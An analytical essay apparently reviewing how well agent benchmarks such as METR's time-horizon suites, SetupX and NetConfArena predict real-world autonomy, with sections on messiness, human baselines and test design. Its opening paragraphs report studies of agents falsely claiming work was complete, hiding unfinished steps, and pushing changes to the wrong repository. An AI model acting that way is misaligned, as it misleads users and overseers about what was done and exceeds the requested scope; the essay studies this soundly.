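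Newer models still make this mistake in ordinary programming. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, reports that agents declared a step complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of the steps they failed and 73% of the steps they passed. If half of all steps pass, a step reported this way has only a 58% chance of having passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

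Agents also often fail to disclose missing work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had left a review unfinished claimed it was complete in 52.8% of cases, didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, but it did not test this explanation. The rate of false claims also varies between models and scaffolds. Among agents that control robots, *CodeActionBench* (2026) found false claims of success in 15.0% of failed attempts with the model Astra, and in 34.2% and 26.8% with Claude Opus in two different set-ups.

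Some false reports of success come from mistakes about the environment. A developer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, asked an agent to confirm that a feature was fully working. The agent reviewed the code, ran some checks and replied that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed with an error because the database lacked a column that the new code needed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. The request concerned a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded the changes to the main repository. In both cases the agent's checks went well but did not cover something that the user's desired result depended on.

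### Learning from earlier failures

The argument that test scores overstate autonomy holds only if agents do not recover the lost performance in the field. SetupX is a useful test of this premise because it measures how often an agent can get an unprepared project working and whether records of earlier failures help.

Zhou and colleagues gave their agent a store of about 600 lessons from previous set-ups. Each lesson contains the error messages that identify a problem, advice on its cause, commands that may fix it and a record of how often the lesson has helped. When the agent meets an error, a second agent searches the store for the ten closest matches and picks up to three. The first agent saves a copy of the container, tries a fix and restores the copy if the fix fails. Restoring the copy addresses the problem in the FHEMPY example, where one bad repair led to further conflicts.

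They tested the system on 100 Python projects from EnvBench, after removing every lesson that came from those projects.

| Version | Projects set up |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, for comparison | 73% |
| SetupX without the stored lessons | 82% |
| SetupX with the lessons | 92% |
| With 1,770 misleading entries added | 88% |
| With the misleading entries, and no agent to pick among the matches | 81% |
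| With the lessons, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% |

All rows but the last use the same model, qwen3.5-plus. The lessons from failures on some projects added 10 percentage points on others, as one would expect if many causes recur. Zhou and colleagues ran each version only once, so by a rough calculation the true gain could be anywhere between 1 and 19 points. The benefit disappeared when the store contained bad advice and nothing filtered it out.

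Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 made no difference, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the design of the system matters more than the model. But they did not run Opus without the lessons, and it might have reached 92% that way. If so, the store would mainly help a cheaper model match Opus.

SetupX's lead over Claude Code is harder to interpret because the scoring may favour SetupX. Zhou and colleagues designed the two AI agents that decided whether each set-up had worked, one looking for faults and the other ruling on them. SetupX also has an internal checker that runs similar tests before SetupX finishes, and Claude Code had none. This difference doesn't affect the comparison of SetupX with and without lessons, since both versions have the checker.

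Their scoring seems stricter than earlier methods. For a set-up tool based on EnvBench, 90% of projects passed the original check for unresolved imports, but only 38% passed when the fault-finding agent tried the imports inside the container. Even the low scores of 2025 were therefore probably too high.

The fourth premise is mostly false for ordinary Python projects, because an agent that starts with nothing installed gets 82% to 92% of them working. On DeployBench, the best model managed only 51%. Suppose the software doesn't run at the start of a quarter of field tasks, and an agent would succeed at 96% of tasks in a working container and at none otherwise. The test score would then overstate the agent's success in the field by about 2 percentage points if it can repair 92% of the broken machines, and by about 12 points if it can repair 51%.

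### Which failures are becoming rarer

Missing packages and build tools seem to be a shrinking problem. In 2025, the best agent left unresolved imports in more than nine out of ten EnvBench Python projects. The tool that Zhou and colleagues tested a year later left them in one out of ten, but the projects in that test were probably easier. Among 20 projects that involved build tools, SetupX with its lessons had no failures and Claude Code had five. Missing packages and build tools produce clear error messages, and many people have met these errors before.

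Incomplete installations are more persistent. They contributed to five of SetupX's eight remaining failures, more than any other cause. Systems made of several connected programs are harder still. Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX on 22 of them, and human reviewers judged that it set up 6 completely and 11 with small gaps.

One of SetupX's partial failures was ERPNext, a business management system. The current source code needed Python 3.14, but the container had 3.11. SetupX detected the conflict and worked around it by installing Python 3.13 with an older release of the framework ERPNext runs on. Both packages then loaded without errors, but the system was unusable because the database server never started and the tool that normally installs the system's apps was missing. A competing agent using the same model kept Python 3.11 and could not install the framework.

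None of these set-up studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Both would probably repair more of the visible errors, but false reports of success may not decline as quickly. An agent that fixes every error it can see will fail mainly where its own checks find nothing wrong, so even if it fails less often overall, it could report a larger share of its failures as successes.

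## Messy tasks and missing context in time-horizon tests

Researchers can change a task's environment while keeping the task fixed, for example by altering a screen or leaving out a library. METR's time-horizon tests run each task in only one environment, but an analyst can use them to check whether agents do worse on tasks with the complications of real work than the tasks' length would predict.

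In 2025, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 complications that tasks can have, which they called messiness. The table sorts these into features of the environment and features of the task, a division that Kwa and colleagues did not make. A feature belongs to the environment if a builder could remove it without changing the task.

| Factor | A task has it if | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in important ways even when the agent does nothing | Environment |
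| Irreversible mistakes | A weak newcomer would be fairly likely to do lasting damage early on | Environment |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting state | Environment |
| Limited resource | The agent must ration something it can't replace, such as queries to a checker | Environment |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused a result | Environment |
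| No verification provided | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer | Environment |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out something it couldn't know in advance | Either |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others, or run several processes, in real time | Either |
| Exploited weakness | An opponent takes advantage of poor decisions | Either |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | Either |
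| Real-life source | The task represents real work that nobody has simplified | Task |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A person has to judge part of the result | Task |
| Implicit requirements | The result must be useful in ways the instructions don't spell out | Task |
| Unclear scoring | Hidden scoring rules leave the agent unsure what to aim for | Task |
| Self-modification | The agent must change its own code or build itself a tool | Task |
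| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself better at a wide range of tasks | Task |

A builder could remove four of the factors in some tasks but not in others. For example, a builder could often supply missing information, as the experts did in WorkWorlds when they picked the files, but not if the purpose of the task is to find that information.

None of the 16 messiness factors concerns conflicting software versions, missing permissions or unfamiliar menus. Even if a task has a messiness score of zero, an agent could complete it on one machine and fail it on another.

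### The penalty for messiness

Two contractors and a researcher recorded which messiness factors were present in each task from METR's two suites of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The mean score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then subtracted the success rate predicted by a task's length from the actual rate, and compared the difference with the task's messiness score. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. At that rate, agents would score almost 39 percentage points lower on a task with a messiness of 8 than on an average task of the same length. For an agent with a 50% chance of success, one extra point of messiness goes with about the same drop as making the task 50% longer,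 assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Messiness accounts for a quarter of the variation in success that length doesn't explain (R² = 0.25).

The 8.1 points could be too high, because METR chose factors that seemed likely to trouble the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the relationship. The figure could also be too low, because messier tasks tend to be longer and METR had fitted its success curve to length alone, so some of the effect of messiness was already counted as an effect of length. If messiness and the logarithm of length had a correlation of 0.5, a regression of this kind would recover only about three quarters of the true effect.

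It is also unclear how much of the penalty comes from the environment. Kwa and colleagues report a single slope for the total score, and several environmental factors were rare in these tasks, so the penalty may come largely from features such as vague scoring or the need to look for information.

### Progress on messier tasks

Agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks that take people less than an hour into two groups by messiness. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups and showed no sign of leveling off in the messier one. At that rate, agents improved enough to offset one point of messiness roughly every six months, which suggests that mild messiness delays success rather than preventing it.

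However, a suite with no task above a messiness score of 8 can only compare tidy tasks with moderately messy ones. If progress stalls on work that scores 12, these data would not show it. Extending the regression line doesn't help, because at a score of 15 it predicts a success rate 96 percentage points below that of an average task, which is possible only if agents almost always complete the average task.

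In one small test, Kwa and colleagues deliberately changed an environment. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research papers, and the original instructions referred to "the AR report". In the altered version, folders had random numbers for names, files had names like "final" or "my_file", and the instructions said only that the answer was in one of the resources.

| Version | Success of OpenAI's o1 | Time people needed |
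|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled names | 50% | 53 minutes |

People took more than twice as long on the modified version, but the agent did better. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. Kwa and colleagues made only about a hundred runs, so the 16-point gain could be chance, and they changed the instructions as well as the files. The test still suggests that a change that makes an environment harder for people may not make it harder for an agent.

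### Newcomers and maintainers

A time horizon also depends on which people METR times. On five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's usual maintainers. Kwa and colleagues split one of these issues in two. Three models also attempted the issues, and maintainers graded every solution as they would a colleague's pull request, giving partial credit for work that needed only minor changes.

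Contractors attempted four of the six resulting tasks. The table compares o1's average score on these four tasks with the success rates that the horizon formula predicts from each group's times. The predictions use o1's horizon of 39 minutes and again assume that its 80% horizon is a fifth as long.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from contractor's time | o1's average score |
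|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: missing file in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 85% | 35% | 88% |
| 8: reweighting in a resampling method | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 29% | 0% |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 85% | 38% | 85% |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 85% | 32% | 0% |
| Average | | | 80% | 33% | 43% |

On average, the contractors' times predict o1's score better than the maintainers' times do, which supports METR's advice to think of a time horizon as work for a new hire. But neither group's times would have predicted which two issues o1 could handle. Issue 11 was among the quickest for maintainers, yet no model fully solved it in about 30 attempts.

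Contractors often didn't know the tools, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking data files). Models knew the tools but had trouble navigating the larger codebase. The time a human takes is therefore an imperfect correction for an unfamiliar environment, because it includes time spent learning things the agent already knows and may not reflect what the agent finds hard.

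The ratio of contractors' time to maintainers' time, which ranged from 5 to 18, is also a poor guide to longer tasks. Contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes on each issue, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project than a multiplier. If an agent has an 8-hour horizon in contractors' time, dividing by the ratio gives 27 to 96 minutes of a maintainer's work, while subtracting the extra minutes gives six and a half to seven hours. Four small issues are too few to show which method is right, and getting to know a large project could take weeks.

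SWE-bench Verified provides some evidence that being new to a codebase adds a fixed amount of time to a task. Its annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, but the two they tried from the one-to-four-hour group took two to three hours, as expected. A fixed addition could also help explain why Fithian found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard for AI, since newcomers may spend much of a short task getting oriented.

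The choice of human comparison can change the apparent speed of progress. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The annotators' short time estimates for easy tasks lowered the weaker models' horizons most. This is probably part of why the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same year.

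### Passing the tests and finishing the work

Agents may also disappoint at work because automatic tests check only part of what a user needs. METR measured this in August 2025 with 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that the maintainers could not have accepted any of them without changes.

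All four had too few tests of their own. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other weaknesses in the code, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job, so the agent's work was useful but incomplete.

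This gap comes from scoring rather than the environment, because METR judged the same solution, from the same run on the same prepared machine, by two standards. Moving the agent to an unprepared machine could have lowered its success by either standard, but the experiment didn't test that. A researcher who compares a benchmark's automatic score with a company's acceptance rate will measure the effects of scoring and environment together, and could easily blame the company's computers for rejections caused by missing documentation.

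Standards for accepting code also vary. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and testing, so a small company might have merged some of the same code. Because only four solutions passed, the true acceptance rate for passing solutions could be as high as about 50%, even though none of the four was acceptable. The agent was also basic and much weaker than current agents.

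Under automatic scoring, these real projects were not obviously harder than METR's benchmark tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so its 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what the curve predicts. Working on real code in a prepared environment seems to have lowered the agent's success rate only a little. But the margin of error is plus or minus 19 percentage points, and the projects were well documented, with all their discussions in public, whereas companies often leave some of that information unwritten.

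### Horizons in other kinds of work

Time horizons vary far more between kinds of work than the messiness regression suggests. Besides the 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer use, METR, in its 2026 note on the measure's limits, put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about 2 minutes. Horizons for mathematics, however, were fairly similar to those for software. METR found similar exponential growth across domains despite the different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

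These gaps reflect the work as well as the environment. Even within software, the effort a task takes a human does not always predict how hard it is for a model. METR's note mentions OpenAI's finding that the price of freelance software jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with a model's success on them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he puts METR-style horizons at 33 times those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those for Google's. The METR-style figures are converted from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly on the same models. The ratios also reflect differences in tasks, scoring and people's familiarity with the work, so they don't show how much a change of environment alone shortens the horizon. Still,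 they make it hard to argue that a benchmark horizon applies unchanged to everyday research.

### How far the criticism goes

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that the METR chart has almost no value as evidence. He points out that no model in the 2025 paper scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and says this should be the main result because those tasks most resemble real work. But the messier tasks are also longer, so part of the low score reflects length. The figure is also out of date, because agents have improved greatly since the paper was published.

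Witkin's criticism of the human times is stronger. Each task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people METR found through its professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts, it found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in a normal job.

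Other corrections would lengthen the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler included them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger people had taken on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length. He suggests that true experts would save the most time on long tasks, which would compress the scale and make progress look slower. In the repository and SWE-bench comparisons, however, familiarity saved proportionally more time on short tasks, and correcting for that would make progress look faster. Both comparisons are tiny, but they are measurements, whereas Witkin's suggestion is a conjecture about what a better sample would show.

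He also worries that models may have seen solutions during training. In March 2026, METR recalculated horizons without its public tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The fall may reflect a strength in that kind of task, but a handful of tasks can still move a horizon by 40%.

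METR concedes that making tasks realistic is difficult. AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate performance in the field, METR would need to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

The messiness score may also have become less useful as agents have changed. A 2026 reanalysis looked for simple properties that explain why agents do better on some METR tasks than on others of the same length. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 properties, including whether mistakes were easy to undo, whether the agent could check its own score and whether known methods were enough. The analyst then compared these grades with how far the success rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, were above or below the rate predicted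 from task length.

The three properties that had seemed most promising in advance all had small effects, and one was in the opposite direction to that expected. In the wider set, only one property, whether known methods were sufficient, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one of three measures.

The reanalysis doesn't directly contradict the 2025 regression. Its margins of error were wide, and sixteen factors can have a detectable combined effect even when each is too weak to detect separately. Kwa and colleagues had also predicted that their factors would work less well for much later models, because they had chosen the factors with earlier models' weaknesses in mind. But the reanalysis makes it unwise to use 8.1 points per factor as a correction for a current agent, and even less wise to apply that figure to environmental factors alone.

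### Longer and more open-ended suites

METR's expanded suite of about 230 tasks was already giving imprecise results in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The best agents have since become too capable for the suite to measure well.

Longer tests since then have made the contrast between tidy and messy work clearer. In April, METR announced that agents had completed some programming tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. These tasks come from MirrorCode, a benchmark that gives agents a precise specification to check their work against. METR has suggested that agents may do so well on it because of that specification or because they were trained on similar tasks.

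Kinniment and colleagues' November suite also includes tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither weakness comes from the environment, since better files or a working installation would not show an agent which evaluation is worth building.

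## Designing tests across many environments

METR's suites run each task in a single environment. A tester who wants to measure how much an agent's success varies across environments has to choose how many environments to use and how many runs to make in each, much as a pollster chooses how many towns to visit and how many people to interview in each.

### How many environments, and how many runs

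Suppose the tester draws *E* environments at random from the range in which people will use the agent, and makes *n* runs in each. The variance of the average success rate is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{E\,n}$$

where σ²_E is the between-environment variance and σ²_R is the run-to-run variance. Extra runs in the same environments reduce only the second term, while extra environments reduce both.

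In the ten-site example, the two variances are 0.111 and 0.087. If the sites come from a large population with the same mix, 100 runs give the following precision.

| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

Preparing an environment usually costs more than running an agent in it, which is a reason to make several runs in each. If an environment costs *c*_E to prepare and each run costs *c*_R, a tester with a fixed budget gets the most precise average from

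$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_E}{c_R} \times \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_E^2}}$$

runs per environment. With the variances above, that is about nine runs if an environment costs 100 times as much as a run, and one run if the costs are equal.

Running an agent once per environment gives a valid average and standard error, but the tester can't tell whether failures come from the environment or from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by an AI judge, and uses three runs per combination because one isn't enough to measure the noise.

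With only a few runs per site, chance alone makes the sites look different. If an agent had a 73% success rate at every site and ran five times at each, its observed rates would have a standard deviation of 0.20. A tester should therefore subtract the variance due to chance, σ²_R/*n*, from the variance of the observed rates before attributing the remaining spread to the sites.

Testers need much larger samples to include rare kinds of environment. A sample of twenty has an 82% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of the field, and a tester needs about 300 environments for a 95% chance of including it. In METR's January 2026 note on time horizons, Thomas Kwa similarly estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, a perfect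 agent would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Repeating runs in the same environment

Most research on agents' reliability repeats a task in one environment. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) repeats desktop tasks from OSWorld. GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

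An agent's score can vary widely between runs even when every run starts from the same state. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents work in real business software that the testers reset before each run, yet one agent's score on one accounting task ranged from 0 to 0.679. Much of this variation averages out across a whole benchmark, but enough remains to mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those runs would establish only that one agent is better in the benchmark's own containers.

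Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words does not make its results consistent across attempts at the same task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two small models succeeded in all three attempts on more tasks than before, but a third did so on fewer. All three still had tasks on which they succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

The same team made one of the few direct comparisons between repeating a task on an unchanged desktop and repeating it on cosmetically different ones. They ran each task three times on the original desktop, then replaced two of those runs with runs on the altered desktops.

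| Model | Three successes, same desktop | Three successes, varied desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The table understates the effect of a changed desktop on Claude because one run in three used the unchanged desktop. Claude's success rate per run was about 4 percentage points lower on an altered desktop. For GPT-5, the wording of the request mattered more than changes to the desktop. Rewriting the instructions to state what the scoring program would check raised the rate at which GPT-5 succeeded in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%.

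### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement, is a general method for separating such effects. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as tasks, scaffolds or repeated runs. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict how dependable a planned test would be with, say, twice as many tasks or three more scaffolds.

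The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

where σ²_o is the variance from real differences between the things being compared, such as models, and σ²_δ is the variance from conditions that could change their order. A coefficient of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same under other acceptable conditions.

This coefficient does not count it as error when a condition lowers every agent's score equally. Claims about field autonomy usually need a coefficient for absolute scores, which does.

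*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applied the method to 22 agent benchmarks in October 2026. On the nine with the most data, the coefficient for ranking complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, was between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model that leads in one scaffold may trail in another. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model-only coefficients by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the coefficient would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

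Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks was far more effective, raising the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would bring it to 0.71 for roughly $8,000, while running everything costs more than $47,000. The sampling formula applies the same reasoning to environments instead of benchmarks. But each task in the study came with only one prepared environment, so the environment's effect can't be separated from the task's. Absolute scores were also considerably less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

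*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) splits the variance on a code benchmark into differences between tasks and differences between runs. Tasks account for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so repeated runs can remove at most the remaining 5% to 41%. Each task has only one environment.

Repeated runs accounted for a larger share of the variance in scores in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), where the tasks were harder. Each of the four tasks required an agent to find and operate a specialist scientific model, for instance to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each task five times in each of 432 configurations. They varied the information in the prompt, the time limit, the size of the model, whether the agent used written reasoning and whether it was asked to check its answer. In 42%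 of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

They recommend about five runs per configuration. A standard formula for the reliability of an average supports that figure. If configurations account for a share *r* of the variance in single runs, the reliability of an average over *k* runs is

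$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging five runs raises the reliability (*r*) of a score from 0.46 to 0.81. The agent always worked in a sandbox with the specialist models and their software already installed, so none of the variance comes from differences between machines. The amount of explanation in the prompt about which specialist model to use and how to run it had the largest effect, exceeding that of model size on all three tasks where the comparison was possible. Workplaces also differ in how much they explain, since some have good documentation and others have none. To measure the effect of that difference, an experimenter would have to put the explanation in the agent's files instead of its prompt.

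*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the environment systematically. In this benchmark, agents configure small networks of emulated routers. It has 96 task templates, each with five instances that share the same goal and layout but differ in router names, connections, address ranges and similar details. Liu and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and reasoning mode on all 480 instances.

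Differences between instances of the same template, together with run-to-run variance, accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores, and between 33.0% and 85.7% depending on the combination. Broad categories of task, such as different routing protocols, accounted for a median of only 5.7%. Each agent attempted each instance once, so the benchmark's data cannot separate instance differences from run-to-run variance, and the figures don't establish that changing a few addresses matters more than changing the kind of work. Two or three runs per instance would have been enough to separate the two sources of variance.

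A small detail in a task can affect whether an agent passes. One task specified link addresses beginning 192.168, but the agent replaced them with its own scheme beginning 10. The new configuration was coherent but failed the tests, which checked for the specified addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents in such cases fall back on patterns familiar from their training data. If so, the agent might have passed a version of the task that specified addresses beginning 10.

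The ranking of the eight combinations was much more stable than their scores. The ranking within a typical subcategory of task had a correlation of 0.93 with the overall ranking. A company could therefore use the benchmark to identify the better agent for this kind of work, but would have little idea how often that agent would succeed on the company's own network.

Small studies give very uncertain answers to these questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested models' safety with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A pilot test in four environments would probably estimate between-environment variance just as imprecisely.

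### Ways to build varied environments

The sampling formula assumes that the tester has many environments to draw from. Researchers obtain them in six main ways, which differ in realism, cost and how easily others can reproduce the results. Builders also need to know that each task is possible in each environment, since a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether an environment is broken or the agent can't handle it.

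| Method | Realism | Cost of another environment | Reproducibility | Check that the task is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Real structure, narrow range | Very low once a template exists | High | Run a reference solution |
| Injected faults | Real kinds of fault, artificial frequency | Very low | High if the timing is fixed | Confirm that the agent could detect the fault |
| Successive versions | Plausible changes to a simplified system | Low | High | Complete a reference walkthrough in each version |
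| Generation by AI | Often low | A few dollars | High once saved | Run automatic validators and trial agents |
| Copies of real systems | High | High | High if the copy is complete | Have an expert do the task |
| Live systems | Highest | High, with a risk of damage | Low | Have a person attempt the task at about the same time |

Designers can randomise an environment's parameters in tests as well as in training, a method known in robotics as domain randomisation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a robot's vision system entirely on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it could then locate real objects. OpenAI later trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in simulations whose physical properties varied over increasingly wide ranges. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Agents trained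 on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, a weakness that a test on the training levels would have missed.

NetConfArena's builders started from router manuals, public tutorials and practice exercises. They produced each template in four steps.

1. A language model extracts the network layout, the goal and a worked solution from the source, and writes tests for the goal. Human reviewers check the result.
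2. A program builds the network in an emulator, applies the worked solution and runs the tests. If any fail, the language model revises the task and the program tries again.
3. The builders replace details such as names and addresses with parameters. Each has a list of permitted values and constraints, for example that two address ranges must not overlap.
4. A random seed selects the values, and a program writes them into the starting network, the worked solution and the tests, so that all three agree.

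Anyone with the same seed gets the same network, but the variation is narrow, because five instances of a template are still the same small network with different labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that parameters do not create fundamentally different situations. The check in the second step applies to the original task, before the parameters exist. Running the worked solution again in each instance would catch any combination of values that makes the task impossible, which might otherwise be mistaken for heterogeneity.

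Testers inject faults deliberately because some conditions are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Hardware and software engineers have long done this. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies one version, chaos engineering, to agents and traces it to tools that Netflix built to make its own services fail. The tester places a program between the agent and its tools to delay, alter or block selected responses. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses this method to inject wrong content, late replies and incorrectly formatted responses into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

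A fault is a fair test of judgment only if the agent could find out about it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with an airline booking tool that reports it has changed a reservation when it has not. The benchmark includes a fault like this only if an agent could discover the truth through ordinary use before relying on the false report, in this case by looking up the reservation again.

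Even when evidence against false information is available, an agent may not look at it before using the information. Among 1,191 runs with faults, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The agent saw the evidence before first using the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27. An evaluator who concluded that the agent ignored the evidence in all 44 runs would be wrong about most of them. An agent that doesn't check needs a different fix from one that checks and disregards the result.

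Companies' software changes over time, so an agent that works in March may fail in June. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called "programmable evolution" to reproduce such changes. It describes a system as a graph whose points are pieces of information, such as a customer's number or the contents of an order, and whose connections are the tools that lead from one piece to another.

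A language model proposes a change to the graph. The change can add a capability such as payment by instalments, add a shortcut between two pieces of information, or remove a tool. AI agents then rewrite the affected code, and automatic tests check it before the next change begins. For each version, the program picks a connected part of the graph, writes a task that needs it, creates the necessary records and completes the task once as a reference. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of an online shop and 20 of an airline's booking system. They report that 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions had no defects in the tools, and they filtered out the rest.

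The agents' scores, measured as the share of a task's steps that they completed, varied considerably between versions of the shop.

| Model | Original | Capability added | Then shortcuts added | Then tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

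All five models scored lower after the tools disappeared than in the version just before, by 3 to 32 points. This is a more natural comparison than the one Li and colleagues make between the last column and the first, which shows a decline for every model but Gemini. GPT-5 also made more tool calls after the removal, often because it kept trying tools that no longer worked. Giving the agents a record of their work in an earlier version usually reduced the number of calls but often lowered success too, presumably because the system had since changed.

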